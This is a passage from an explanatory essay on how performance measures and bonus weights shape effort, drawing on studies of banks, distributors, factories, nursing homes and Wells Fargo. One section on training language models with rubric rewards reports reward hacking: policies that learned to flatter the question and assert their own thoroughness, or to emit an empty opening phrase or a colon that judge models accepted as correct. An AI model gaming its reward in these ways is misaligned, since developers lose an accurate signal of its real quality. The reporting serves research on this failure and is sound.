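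Judgement also causes problems unrelated to favouritism. Dai and colleagues review several studies in which supervisors who rate by judgement give everyone similar, generous ratings, which weakens the incentive to improve. These tendencies are stronger when supervisors find it difficult to gather information or have close ties to the people they rate. Woods (2008), in *Subjective Adjustments to Objective Performance Measures*, studied supervisors who could adjust objective scores up or down, using 434 measures of 111 managers at a very large internal audit organisation, and found both benefits and drawbacks.

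Formulas can also crowd out judgement where a firm wants both. The Journal of Accountancy summarises a 2015 study suggesting that evaluators who use numerically weighted scales are less likely to allow for things outside the employee's control. A superior who fills in a weighted form may feel that no further judgement is needed. A flood that closed a branch for three weeks would then count against its manager, even though everyone knew she could do nothing about it.

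One field experiment suggests that judgement works better when the judge knows more about each person's work. A German retail bank gave supervisors in some branches, but not others, detailed figures on what each employee contributed to profit. According to *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, effort and profits rose where supervisors had the figures. The accompanying model suggests this is because a supervisor without data has to find out for herself what people are doing, so the more people she supervises, the less she knows about each of them and the weaker their incentive to work.

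### Weighted checklists and overall scores from a judge model

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2025) directly tests the bank's choice between formula and judgement, using models whose answers are graded against a rubric. The paper compares a model trained on a weighted checklist with one trained on a judge model's overall score.

They trained a small open model on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, a similar number of science questions. For each question, a larger language model wrote a rubric of roughly 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each by importance, using a reference answer as a guide. In the formula version, the reward was

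$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is a weight that the researchers attached to the criterion's label. In the judgement version, the judge read the same rubric and gave the answer an overall rating, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also trained a model on overall ratings from a judge that had no rubric.

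In the earlier heart attack example, the weighted checklist ranked an answer that left out the ambulance above one that said only to call one. A judge that reads the whole rubric can rate the first answer very low because it might kill the patient. This avoids having to work out a weight large enough to guarantee a low rating, but nobody can be sure the judge will give one.

On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model trained on rubric-guided overall ratings scored nearly 30% higher, in relative terms, than the one trained on ratings without a rubric. As at the German bank, a judge with detailed criteria gave better incentives than a judge without them. The rubric-guided ratings also worked better than the weighted checklist, which goes against what the retail bank's history might suggest, because a formula eventually replaced judgement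 there.

The evidence that overall ratings work better than checklists is weaker than the evidence that having a rubric helps. The researchers set the checklist weights by hand, and fitting them to ranked examples, as Mu and colleagues did for safety, might close the gap. HealthBench also uses a language model to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. If that grader and the judge used in training both rewarded the same irrelevant features, the trained model's test score would overstate how good a doctor would find its answers.

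### Biased judges and policies that exploit them

Judge models do reward irrelevant features of an answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list, adding length but no information. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The judges also tended to favour answers based on the order in which they appeared. These models are old now, and the drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that a stronger judge rewards crude padding much less often. In the same work, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

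The closest parallel to the branch managers' complaint is a judge that prefers its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text showed a stronger preference for it, and training them to recognise it more accurately increased the preference. This supports the earlier worry that a grader closely related to the model in training, like the one Mu and colleagues used, may favour what the model already writes.

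At the retail bank, a biased superior handed out some bonuses unfairly. In training, a judge's bias also changes what the policy produces. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on rubric scores learned to open answers by praising the user's question and to close them by declaring how thorough they were. The judge took the declarations as evidence of quality. The researchers had to write extra criteria against both habits.

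*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. A policy was being trained to solve problems, and a judge model compared each answer with the correct one. Training collapsed because the policy learned to write only a short opening phrase, of the kind that usually comes before a worked solution, and the judge kept marking it correct. The researchers then tried such phrases, and single punctuation marks such as a colon, on a range of judges. Many judges, including some large commercial models, accepted them as correct answers at least some of the time.

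A branch manager would have found it hard to exploit her superior this way. She received four ratings a year, the superior's criteria shifted between them, and she might have changed jobs before she worked out what raised her score. A policy gets many thousands of scores from a judge whose instructions and blind spots stay the same. This consistency makes the judge fairer than the bank's superiors, but it also makes a hidden preference far easier for training to find.

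Judge models are at least easier to check than human superiors. A developer can show a judge the same two answers in the opposite order, or add a meaningless sentence to one of them, and see whether the score changes. Nobody could rerun a quarter at the bank to see whether a superior would give the same rating twice. A developer can also score a few thousand answers both by formula and by judgement, then estimate which criteria the overall rating follows. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer had to make that estimate from years of bank records.

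A superior who used considerations outside the scorecard might have known something relevant, such as that a rival had opened across the street. A judge model usually has only the question, the rubric and the answer, so when it departs from the rubric it has little to go on except how the answer is written. Errors are also harder to notice. The bank learned from branch managers' objections that its ratings had gone wrong, but a developer gets no such objections from a policy, and if the judge rewards empty phrases, the developer sees the reward go up.

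Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by retraining it on about 20,000 examples of empty openings labelled as wrong. The retrained judge almost never accepted such phrases, even on kinds of question that the added examples did not cover. The fix was easy once the trick was known, but by then the trick had already ruined a training run.

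## How managers respond to the weights in a plan

A firm that puts a weight on customer satisfaction expects its managers to spend more effort on customers, as the linear model predicts. The cleanest test would be to give many similar managers plans that differ only in their weights and watch what they do, but firms rarely allow that. Most of the useful evidence comes from firms that changed the measures for some managers while others stayed on the old plan, though other things usually changed at the same time.

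### A scorecard bonus in one division of a firm

Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, studied a multinational distributor of heating and plumbing products. The company appears to be the supplier mentioned earlier, which scored each result 3 for green, 1.5 for amber or 0 for red. A journal published the study a year later as *Performance Pay and Managerial Experience in Multitask Teams*, with the same main conclusions.

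Until August 2002, the firm's two largest UK divisions paid each branch a percentage of its profit, and the branch manager divided the money among the staff at his discretion. Senior managers worried that this bonus led branches to compete with one another for customers and to neglect customer loyalty and relations with suppliers. One division therefore switched to a scorecard bonus, while the other kept the profit bonus. The firm put the scorecard on hold in July 2004.

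The scorecard gave equal weight to 17 measures, including return on capital, customer retention and staff turnover, although the firm never collected usable data on one of them, personal development. Branches earned points every month, and in 2003 a point was worth £1 to each branch worker and more to managers. A worker in a branch with a perfect score would have earned £51 a month, or about 5% of a typical salary of £12,000. The firm set aside just under £2 million for the scheme, about what it had spent on the old bonus.

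Griffith and Neely matched each of 156 scorecard branches to the nearest branch of the other division, which was 4.5 kilometres away on average. Both divisions sold to builders, so a local slump would affect both. They adjusted for weather and building activity because the scorecard division sold more products for outdoor use and new buildings. They used monthly accounts from August 1999 to July 2005 to compare the gap between paired branches before and after the scheme began.

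| Monthly figure per branch | Average in scorecard branches | First year of scheme | Second year | Year after the scheme went on hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £152,500 | +£8,305* | +£8,903* | +£6,916 |
| Gross profit | £45,700 | +£1,512* | +£2,565* | +£1,835 |
| Transport costs | £4,200 | +£704* | +£1,014* | +£1,154* |
| Labour costs | £14,900 | +£192 | +£675* | +£933* |
| Infrastructure costs | £7,600 | +£91 | +£183 | +£667* |
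| Trading profit | £15,300 | +£771 | +£995 | −£1,018 |

Asterisks mark changes that are statistically significant at the 5% level. Sales rose by 5% to 6%, and gross profit, which is sales minus the cost of the goods, rose too. Trading profit, which also subtracts branch running costs, did not rise significantly. The fall in the final column, which came after the scheme had stopped, is not significant either.

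Transport costs rose by 17% in the first year and 24% in the second, much faster than sales. The change in weights may explain this, though Griffith and Neely do not test the idea. Under the profit bonus, every extra pound spent on deliveries reduced the staff bonus pool. On the scorecard, keeping transport below 8% of delivered sales was one of four parts of a single measure, "operational efficiency". Transport still affected the profit measures, but extra deliveries could also help a branch earn points for sales growth and customer retention.

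The comparison covers only what appears in the accounts, so it does not show whether the scheme improved customer satisfaction or staff turnover. Branches earned between 16% and 74% of the available nonfinancial points, with a median of 52%. Griffith and Neely split the branches at that median, and also by their profitability before the scheme.

| Profitability before the scheme | Nonfinancial points during the scheme | Change in monthly sales, first year | Change in monthly trading profit, first year |
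|---|---|---|---|
| Below median | Below median | +£1,665 | −£418 |
| Below median | Above median | +£19,833* | +£2,605* |
| Above median | Below median | +£2,275 | −£1,428 |
| Above median | Above median | +£11,454* | +£2,265* |

Branches that did well on the nonfinancial measures also made more money, whatever their earlier record. Griffith and Neely take this as evidence that the firm had chosen good measures. The table cannot establish that, because it sorts branches by their nonfinancial results during the scheme. A branch that gained a capable new manager in 2002 would probably have improved both its nonfinancial and financial results under any bonus. Some of the nonfinancial measures are also close to sales. "Sales mix", for example, was the growth in sales of selected products, so sorting branches by nonfinancial results partly sorts them by sales growth.

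The comparison also cannot separate the effects of three changes the firm made in the same month. The firm replaced one target with many, replaced the branch manager's discretion with a formula, and began sending managers a detailed monthly report. The managing director of the division that adopted the scorecard was keen on new management methods, and he may have made other changes too.

The estimates may understate or overstate the scheme's effects. The scorecard division's trading profit had been falling relative to the other division's before August 2002 and stopped falling afterwards. If the decline would otherwise have continued, the estimates understate what the scheme achieved. But transport and labour costs stayed high in the year after the scheme ended. Staff may have kept their new habits, or the two divisions may have been diverging for reasons unrelated to the bonus.

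### Why experienced managers responded more

Griffith and Neely interviewed 20 branch managers by telephone, for 45 to 75 minutes each, to find out why branches differed so much. Most liked the scheme, but several said that the figures were unreliable or that they could not control some of the measures. One said he could not control his branch's score for collecting cash, because nothing the branch did would make a customer with no money pay. Another sorted the measures by whether he could influence them, worked on those he could, and said he "just had to leave" the others.

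A more experienced manager had found a way to influence customer retention, which others considered beyond their control. The monthly report might show that a branch had kept 5% fewer customers than a year earlier, but not which customers had left. His counter staff had been with him for years, and they told him when a regular had not come in for a week, so he had a chance to respond.

Griffith and Neely then checked the firm's payroll records. Senior staff had an average of 11.3 years' service. For each additional year, the branch's monthly trading profit rose by a further £185 in the first year of the scheme and £297 in the second. In branches whose manager had more than ten years' experience, monthly trading profit rose by £1,854 in the first year and £2,218 in the second. In branches with less experienced managers, it rose by an insignificant £206 and £70. Age made no difference once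 they accounted for experience.

They conclude that the scorecard's information mattered, not the incentive itself. The small sums support this conclusion. Moving one measure from amber to green earned a branch worker £1.50 a month, which is unlikely to have changed how anyone worked. A monthly report could have had a much larger effect if the manager knew how to use it.

Experience may also be a proxy for something else. The payroll records date from the second year of the scheme, so they may partly reflect which branches were good at keeping senior staff. The advantage of experience also continued after the bonus stopped, at £261 a month for each additional year of service. The relative decline in profit before the scheme was concentrated in branches with less experienced senior staff, and their profits kept falling during the scheme. The researchers controlled for permanent differences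 between branches, but not for trends that already differed before the scheme.

### Weight, distance from the target, and control

The interviews suggest that the distributor's staff put more effort into some measures than others, even though every measure had the same weight. The pay for an hour's work on a measure depends on the money attached to that measure, how far the hour moves the result, and whether the result is at a point where moving it changes the pay.

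Suppose a branch is just short of a green grade for keeping its range in stock, and an hour of phone calls to suppliers would raise its chance of getting there by ten percentage points. The hour is worth 15p a month to each worker, a tenth of the £1.50 at stake. An hour spent chasing a customer who has no money is worth nothing, although cash flow has the same weight. The calls would also be worth nothing if the branch were safely in the green band or deep in the red. The same effect appears in Matějka and Ray's model.

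Since 2004, UK general practitioners have worked under a contract whose Quality and Outcomes Framework gives each practice points on many indicators, such as the share of patients with high blood pressure who have it under control, and pays for each point. The contract is a harder test of whether effort follows points than it looks, because the number of points on an indicator does not show how well it pays for the work. Suppose two indicators carry ten points each, and the points rise evenly as the share of patients treated goes from 40% to 90%. To go from no points to ten, a practice with 200 diabetic patients and 40 stroke patients has to treat another 100 diabetic patients but only another 20 stroke patients, so each additional stroke patient earns it five times as much. The actual contract narrows such gaps by adjusting payments for how common each disease is, but it does not adjust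 for how long each patient takes.

The contract's early results are weak evidence of whether practices favoured the better-paid work. In the first year, practices in England earned more than 90% of the available points on average. When most practices score near the top on most indicators, a heavier weight can make little visible difference. The contract also started everywhere at once, so no practices outside it were available for comparison.

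### Leaving costs out of the profit measure

The choice of profit measure also sets weights, although nobody writes them as percentages. Suppose a plan pays a manager 1% of profit. A sale that brings in £100 and costs £110 lowers her bonus by 10p. If the plan pays 0.5% of profit and 0.5% of revenue instead, the same sale costs her 5p on the profit part and earns her 50p on the revenue part. She now gains 45p from a sale that loses £10, even though the plan still includes profit.

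*Cost Shielding in Executive Bonus Plans* (Bloomfield, Gipper and colleagues, 2020) examined how often boards weaken the weight on costs in this way, and why. It covered 8,000 annual bonus plans for CEOs at 1,442 listed US companies between 2006 and 2017. More than 40% of the plans did not use net income, the final profit figure after all costs. Many used sales or EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of past investments over later years, so that cost doesn't reduce the bonus of a CEO paid on EBITDA.

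The researchers scored sales 3, EBITDA 2, earnings before interest and tax 1, and net earnings and all other measures 0. A plan's score is the average of its measures' scores, so a plan based on sales and EBITDA scores 2.5. The mean score was 0.73, and it rose by nearly 40% over the period. The results were similar when the researchers used the actual weights from companies that disclosed them.

They argue that one reason boards leave costs out is to stop executives from cutting research and advertising, which pay off only in later years. Plans left out more costs at companies with more research and advertising, and at companies with better growth prospects. Companies under investigation by the US securities regulator scored 0.085 higher on the measure of costs left out, or 12% of the mean. Their executives are more likely to lose their jobs, and so are more likely to care mostly about the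 short term.

The other reason is to spare new executives the costs of their predecessors' decisions. CEOs in their first two years scored 0.103 higher than those with nine or more years in the job. The difference was 0.291 among CEOs hired from outside, who had no part in the earlier decisions, and 0.072 among those promoted from within. The use of EBITDA fell by about half over a CEO's first ten years.

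A company that changes its strategy may replace both its CEO and its bonus measures, which would produce the same pattern. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore looked at CEOs who left because of illness or death, which should have little to do with strategy. Their successors' plans again left out more costs than the same companies' plans did in other years.

This is good evidence that boards choose with some care what to leave out, but it doesn't show that executives then behave differently, because the study measures plans, not decisions. In slides on an earlier draft of *Cost Shielding in Executive Bonus Plans*, Sautner raised what he called the "so what?" question. He also suggested a test using a 2005 US accounting rule, which moved the cost of stock options from the footnotes into the profit figure without changing the businesses themselves. Boards that shield their executives on purpose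 should have changed their bonus plans in response.

*EBITDA and Managers' Investment and Leverage Choices* (Rozenbaum, 2019) found that managers who fixate on EBITDA invest too much in capital, as one would expect if they gave less weight to costs that EBITDA omits. The causation may also run the other way, with managers who like to build and buy things preferring to talk about a measure that omits those costs.

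Some companies have done the opposite and added a cost. They pay managers on residual income, which is profit minus a charge for the capital a business uses. Ordinary profit omits that charge. Wallace (1997), in *Adopting residual income-based compensation plans*, compared companies that began paying managers this way with companies that stayed with accounting earnings. According to Sonneveld's summary, the adopters invested less, sold more assets, paid out more to shareholders and got more sales from each unit of assets, all of which the charge should encourage. However, the comparison cannot rule out that the adopters had already decided to slim down, which would have given them a good reason to choose such a plan.

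The effect of a measure also depends on what it replaces. Suppose a division can invest £100,000 in a project that earns £8,000 a year, and the capital charge is 10%. A manager paid on earnings gains from the project, but a manager paid on residual income loses, because the project earns £2,000 less than its capital charge. If the project earned £12,000, it would raise residual income. But if the division already earns 15%, the project would lower its average return, so it would look bad to a manager paid on return on investment. Switching to residual income should therefore reduce investment where managers were paid on earnings, and increase it where they were paid on return on investment. *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?* reports that the two groups did move in opposite directions relative to each other, but the evidence for a change within either group was weaker and mixed.

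### Loan officers with two things to do

In the distributor's scheme, a branch could make up for a red grade on one measure with a green on another. A firm can prevent this by multiplying measures instead of adding them. Kim, Sudhir and Uetake (2022), in *A Structural Model of a Multitasking Salesforce*, studied loan officers at a microfinance lender, which makes small loans to people with little access to ordinary credit. The officers earn incentives for both making new loans and collecting repayments.

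Suppose a loan officer reaches 120% of her target for new loans and 40% of her target for repayment. If the plan averages the two results, her score is 80%, and ten more points of repayment raise it by five points. If the plan multiplies them, her score is 48%, and the same ten points raise it by twelve. Multiplication therefore gives an officer who is strong on new loans more reason to work on repayment, even with the same weights.

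Kim and colleagues estimated a model of how officers divide their effort, and found two types. "Hunters" are better at finding new borrowers, and "farmers" are better at collecting. Both know things about their customers that the bank does not. Hunters used this knowledge against the bank by bringing in borrowers who were bad risks, while farmers used it to collect more effectively. In simulations of other plans, multiplying the measures instead of adding them reduced hunters' harmful specialisation but worsened farmers' performance.

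The simulations also included Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea of splitting the work between people, with hunters only making loans and farmers only collecting them. This used each group's strengths, but it lost more through bad borrowers than it gained in efficiency. A hunter who will never have to collect a loan has less reason to care whether the borrower can repay it. The bank did not try the alternative plans, so these results depend on how accurately the model describes its officers.

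*Loan Officers Impede Graduation from Microcredit* (Rigol and Roth, 2023) reports an experiment with 243 loan officers that changed how officers were paid. Their 2021 draft describes the setting, a large Chilean lender that rewarded officers for the size of their portfolio and for repayment. The lender also offered larger, more flexible loans and relied on the officers to recommend borrowers who were ready for them. An officer who recommended a good borrower presumably risked losing one of her best customers.

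After the change in pay, officers recommended more borrowers. These borrowers repaid the larger loans better than those recommended earlier, and their businesses grew more. This suggests that officers had been holding back their best customers, rather than just neglecting to recommend people. The old plan put no weight on keeping good borrowers on small loans, but its weights on portfolio size and repayment together paid officers to do so. Because the researchers changed the pay themselves, this is stronger evidence of cause than the comparisons between firms. However, it concerns one decision at one lender, and recommending a borrower takes far less effort than serving customers better.

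### Whether broader measurement goes with better results

The studies of single firms cannot show whether companies in general do better with more measures. In *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003) surveyed 140 US financial companies to compare how extensively they used financial and nonfinancial measures to judge performance, set goals, plan investment and report to outsiders.

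Companies that used a broader set of measures than others with similar strategies had higher stock returns over one and three years, but not a higher return on assets or faster sales growth. Investors may have expected later profits, but the accounting results don't support that explanation. The link with stock returns was strongest at companies that had used their measurement systems for longer. This may be because the benefits take time, or because companies abandon systems that don't help, so the ones that last are better.

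Ittner and colleagues also found that companies that measured more than their strategy required did better. The common advice that a company should fit its measures to its strategy implies that they should do worse, as should companies that measure less than required. The researchers set the required amount by what similar companies typically did, and they infer that the typical company in the industry measured too little. The result may also arise because well-run companies have more money and patience for measurement.

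Companies that said they used a balanced scorecard were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but showed almost no difference in accounting or stock market results. Part of the reason may be that most of them put hardly more emphasis on nonfinancial measures than other companies did, and made little use of the chains of cause and effect that Kaplan and Norton recommend. But companies that drew up such chains and put more emphasis on nonfinancial measures performed no better.

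## What happens to work that is hard to measure or left out

A company's bonus records show how managers did on the measures in the plan and very little else. Sales can rise without the company seeing what its staff stopped doing to raise them. Researchers studying neglected work need a second source of information, such as a secret inspection, a regulator's visits or the files of an internal investigation.

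Managers can neglect a task for three reasons. The branch manager with the three-part bonus might stop coaching a new cashier because her plan doesn't measure coaching. She might give up on customer service because only 20 customers answer the satisfaction survey, which makes the score too noisy to reflect her efforts. Or she might neglect service because an afternoon of sales calls raises her bonus more than a month of better service would, even though the plan may measure both profit and satisfaction accurately.

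Each reason has its own remedy. Head office could add a measure of coaching, survey more customers or cut the weight on profit. Most field studies show whether neglect happened, but not which of the three reasons caused it.

### Factory workers and hidden inspectors

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to isolating the effect of a missing measure. The researchers ran nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 at five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian, with 126 workers who did simple jobs such as packing alarms and assembling clock parts. The factories counted each worker's output, but they checked no more than 5% of items for defects and did not record who made which item, so workers risked little by being careless. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and recorded who made it.

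A session typically took three days. On the first, everyone worked as usual. On the second, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. On the third, the two groups swapped. The bonus came to about 40% of base pay.

Compared with the first day, output rose by 9.4% with the encouraging letter and by 25.6% with the bonus. The defect rate, measured as a share of possible mistakes, rose from 0.9% on the first day to 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. These raw averages imply a third more defects with the bonus than with the letter, while the researchers' statistical model gives an increase of 72%. The model uses logarithms, and about a quarter of the hourly records showed no defects, so the researchers had to add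 a tiny number to every record. Going from no defects to one then counts as an enormous proportional increase. They report that the choice of number does not change their conclusions, but the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Output net of defects still rose. Whether the factories gained depends on what a faulty alarm costs once a customer has bought it.

The fall in quality came from the three factories that paid a flat hourly wage. In those factories, the bonus raised output by 29 percentage points more than the letter did and was associated with an estimated 97% increase in the defect rate. In the other two factories, which already paid piece rates, the bonus raised output by only 3.7 points more than the letter did, and the defect rate did not change detectably. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report the same split in the journal version.

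The researchers suggest that the piece-rate workers were already working nearly as fast as they could. If so, the result does not show that piece rates protect quality, because a bonus that hardly raises output gives workers little reason to cut corners. Under the researchers' own model, workers on piece rates would already have let quality slip before the experiment began. The data cannot settle this because the sessions involved different tasks.

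A related experiment supports the idea that workers trade quality for quantity when quality isn't measured. Hossain and List had earlier paid a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, for tasks whose quality the managers could observe. Hong and colleagues report that those workers did not trade quality for quantity. Chetty, Saez and Sandor found a similar result when they paid referees of an economics journal to meet a deadline. The referees worked faster and gave the editor, who knew their names, equally good recommendations. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter. Neither payment depended on quality, but quality did not fall where somebody could connect the work to the person who did it.

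### Nursing homes and public scores

Customers can also reward good performance on a measure. In April 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in six states, and that November it extended them to the whole country. The scores covered a few outcomes, such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. Government inspectors still checked each home on about 190 points, but families found those results hard to compare.

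Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the others. She found no evidence that they had cut staff or other inputs, so they seem to have shifted effort toward the published measures.

Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure*, covers 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002. Some homes in the six states were inspected before the scores appeared and some afterwards, and the other states show what would probably have happened without the scores. The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, against an average of 4.6%, and the share confined to bed also fell. Three other published measures, covering daily activities, moving about and depression, did not change detectably.

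Meanwhile, inspectors issued 1.2 more citations per inspection for care below the minimum standard in two areas that the scores did not cover, residents' quality of life and the home's administration. This was an increase of about a fifth, because homes received roughly five or six citations per inspection in those areas, according to Lu's monthly figures, which Bartel (2017) reproduces in the research review *Multitasking at work*.

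Inspectors in this study still checked the unpublished work, but few families could use the inspection results, so for attracting residents the work was almost unmeasured. Publication raised the stakes on all the published scores, and homes seem to have improved the ones where effort made a difference. Lu points out that even the best nursing cannot enable a resident who has lost all mobility to manage daily activities alone. This is her interpretation of which scores improved, since she did not measure how much work each one took.

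The study covers only about six months after the first scores appeared, and Bartel notes that it could not establish whether residents were worse off. If the published measures mattered most to residents' health, moving effort towards them may have been an improvement.

### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, had measures for the quality of its work, but its staff still neglected quality. In 2016 it agreed to pay regulators $185 million after employees opened as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had never authorised, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Wells Fargo sales practices report*). The bank's independent directors and a law firm then investigated and published their findings in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

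On paper, the bank's incentives were fairly balanced. Branch bankers could earn payments for the number of products they sold per day, for daily profit and for a customer experience score. Sales counted for a third of district managers' incentive pay, alongside profit and customer experience, and usually for 20% to 25% of more senior managers' incentive pay. The head of the division had warned in 2004 that paying staff for daily sales alone would be "asking for trouble".

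Of these measures, sales were the easiest to raise, because a banker can open an account in minutes while a customer's opinion of the bank takes much longer to change. Sales also mattered beyond the bonus. Daily reports ranked managers on sales, some senior bankers called their subordinates several times a day to check progress, and after 2010 performance ratings depended on sales too. Senior managers called their targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them.

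The bank also tracked the share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a token amount. From 2010, district managers risked losing some incentive pay if this share fell below 85%. Some employees got around the rule by moving money into the new account from the customer's existing account, or by depositing their own money and then withdrawing it. A 2016 order by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau listed 1,534,280 deposit accounts that employees might have opened and funded without customers' permission.

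Some managers treated the minimum as a target. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to keep branches' share of funded accounts above 87.5%, and mentioned the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. At 87.5%, a branch that opens 200 accounts can leave 25 empty. Employees also interfered with the customer survey by entering false phone numbers, so that the bank could not reach people who might give a low score. As a result, at least 192 customers' numbers were deleted in one branch.

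The investigators' figures show the problem growing for years and then receding.

| Measure | Early figure | Worst figure | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 288 (second quarter of 2007) | 1,469 (fourth quarter of 2013) | 958 (first quarter) |
| Resulting dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (second quarter of 2007) | 447 (fourth quarter of 2013) | 162 (first quarter) |
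| Share of new accounts that customers funded | About 90% (2005) | Below 80% (2012) | Above 95% |

Allegations peaked in the quarter when a newspaper exposed the practices, and the coverage may have prompted more reports. The share of funded accounts is a better guide, though staff inflated it by faking deposits. This share kept falling for two years after the bank attached a penalty to it. It rose once the bank slowed the growth of its sales goals and put more resources into catching misconduct, so the effect of the slower goal growth alone is unclear.

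The bank set higher daily sales targets for its campaign every January. From 2008 on, a smaller share of accounts was funded in January than in the average month. Staff had the same measures and customers as in other months, so the higher targets are the most likely reason, although customers may also have less money to deposit just after Christmas.

Wells Fargo is therefore a good example of neglect that occurred because another measure was easier to move, but the case cannot isolate that reason, since the quality measures were also easy to fake and there was no similar bank without the sales goals to compare it with. It also provides little evidence about bonuses themselves. The investigators reviewed 1,341 files on employees who had lost their jobs and found that the employees often blamed pressure to sell but seldom the incentive pay. The employees may have been protecting themselves,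 and the files were not a random sample. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that the investigation was independent in name only, because the four directors in charge faced calls for shareholders to vote against them. That is a stronger reason to doubt the report's conclusions about the board than those about the branches.

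### When the measure is noisy

Plans often contain measures dominated by luck, but none of these cases shows people neglecting a task for that reason. *Using Consistently Low Performance to Identify Low-Quality Physician Groups* warns that schemes that pay doctors for quality scores can label a physician group as poor purely by chance. Suppose a practice keeps blood sugar under control in 80% of its diabetic patients over the long run. With 30 such patients, luck alone will typically move the yearly figure by about seven percentage points in either direction. With 300, it will typically move the figure by about two points.

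Whether noise discourages effort depends on the shape of the plan. In the linear model, one more unit of effort adds the same amount to average pay however noisy the measure is, so effort falls only because the principal chooses a smaller weight. When pay depends on hitting a target, noise can reduce effort directly. In Matějka and Ray's model, if a manager expects to finish exactly on target and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, one more point of performance raises her chance of hitting the target by about four percentage points. If the standard deviation is 20, it raises her chance by about two. Doubling the noise therefore halves her incentive, even if the weight stays the same and she does not mind risk.

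To isolate the effect of noisy measurement in the field, a researcher would have to keep the tasks and pay the same and change only how accurately someone sees the results. Manthei and Sliwka's experiment at the German retail bank comes closest, because only some supervisors received profit figures for each employee. The gains in those supervisors' branches are evidence that clearer measurement strengthens incentives, but weaker evidence about whether employees neglect other work, because they may have worked harder on everything.

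*General practice incentives*, a recent review of the international literature, finds that adding performance pay to doctors' other payments probably brings small improvements in care. The gains are larger for intermediate results such as blood sugar, and for steps such as recording a patient's risk factors, than for final health outcomes or patients' experience. In one study it covers, doctors' care improved but smokers' quit rates did not. A doctor decides whether to record that a patient smokes, but whether the patient stops depends mostly on the patient. Quit rates are therefore both noisier and harder for doctors to change. Either difference could explain the result, and the review does not separate the two.

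### Studies that found little or no neglect

Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for*, studied what happened when a large US health insurer began paying its contracted medical groups for quality. They compared the groups' published scores before and after the change with those of a control group, and looked at both rewarded and unrewarded care. They found neither a major improvement in quality nor a notable disruption in care.

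This is reassuring for patients, but it's a weak test of whether rewarded work crowds out other work. If the payments did not lead doctors to do much more of the rewarded work, the doctors had no reason to do less of the rest. Lu agrees with Mullen and colleagues that a provider's response depends on how much it gains from improving a measure relative to the cost of improving it. A scheme that pays too little for difficult work may change nothing.

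Studies in which the rewarded work did increase are more informative, and Hong and colleagues review several of them. In Kenya and India, performance pay for teachers raised the pupil results it rewarded without harming the others. Englmaier, Roider and Sunde made workers more aware of their piece rate, which raised output without significantly affecting quality. Hossain and Li found that workers on a high piece rate improved the quality of their work even though their pay didn't depend on quality, apparently to return a favour. When Fryer and Holden paid students for academic performance, low-achieving students neglected other work but high-achieving students did not.

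Hong and colleagues argue that many studies find little neglect because the employer could see the unrewarded work and the workers expected to stay in their jobs. A teacher whose pupils suddenly do badly in an untested subject may have to explain this to the head teacher, even if it costs her no money. Hong and colleagues also say that some of the studies used temporary or irregular workers, which makes it hard to draw lessons for ordinary jobs.

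Another possibility is that the workers had time to spare. In the Chinese factories, the encouraging letter alone raised output. The evidence on defects is mixed, because the raw defect rate rose but the statistical model showed no increase from the letter. If workers can speed up without becoming less careful, a moderate incentive can use their spare time before it takes effort away from other tasks.

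*General practice incentives* reports mixed findings on care that the payment schemes left out, and some of the findings suggest that this care did not improve. That is a milder result than Lu found in nursing homes, where care got worse on the measures that were not published. The difference would make sense if doctors did most of the paid work on top of what they were already doing.

### What limited the damage

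In the nursing homes, inspectors checked many points of clinical care that the published scores did not cover, and citations on these points did not increase. Quality of life and administration, which had less in common with the scores, got worse. Lu thinks that some of the unscored clinical care shares its work with the published measures. For example, a nurse who spends more time getting a resident out of bed may also notice a wound. She thinks these gains offset the staff time lost to the published measures.

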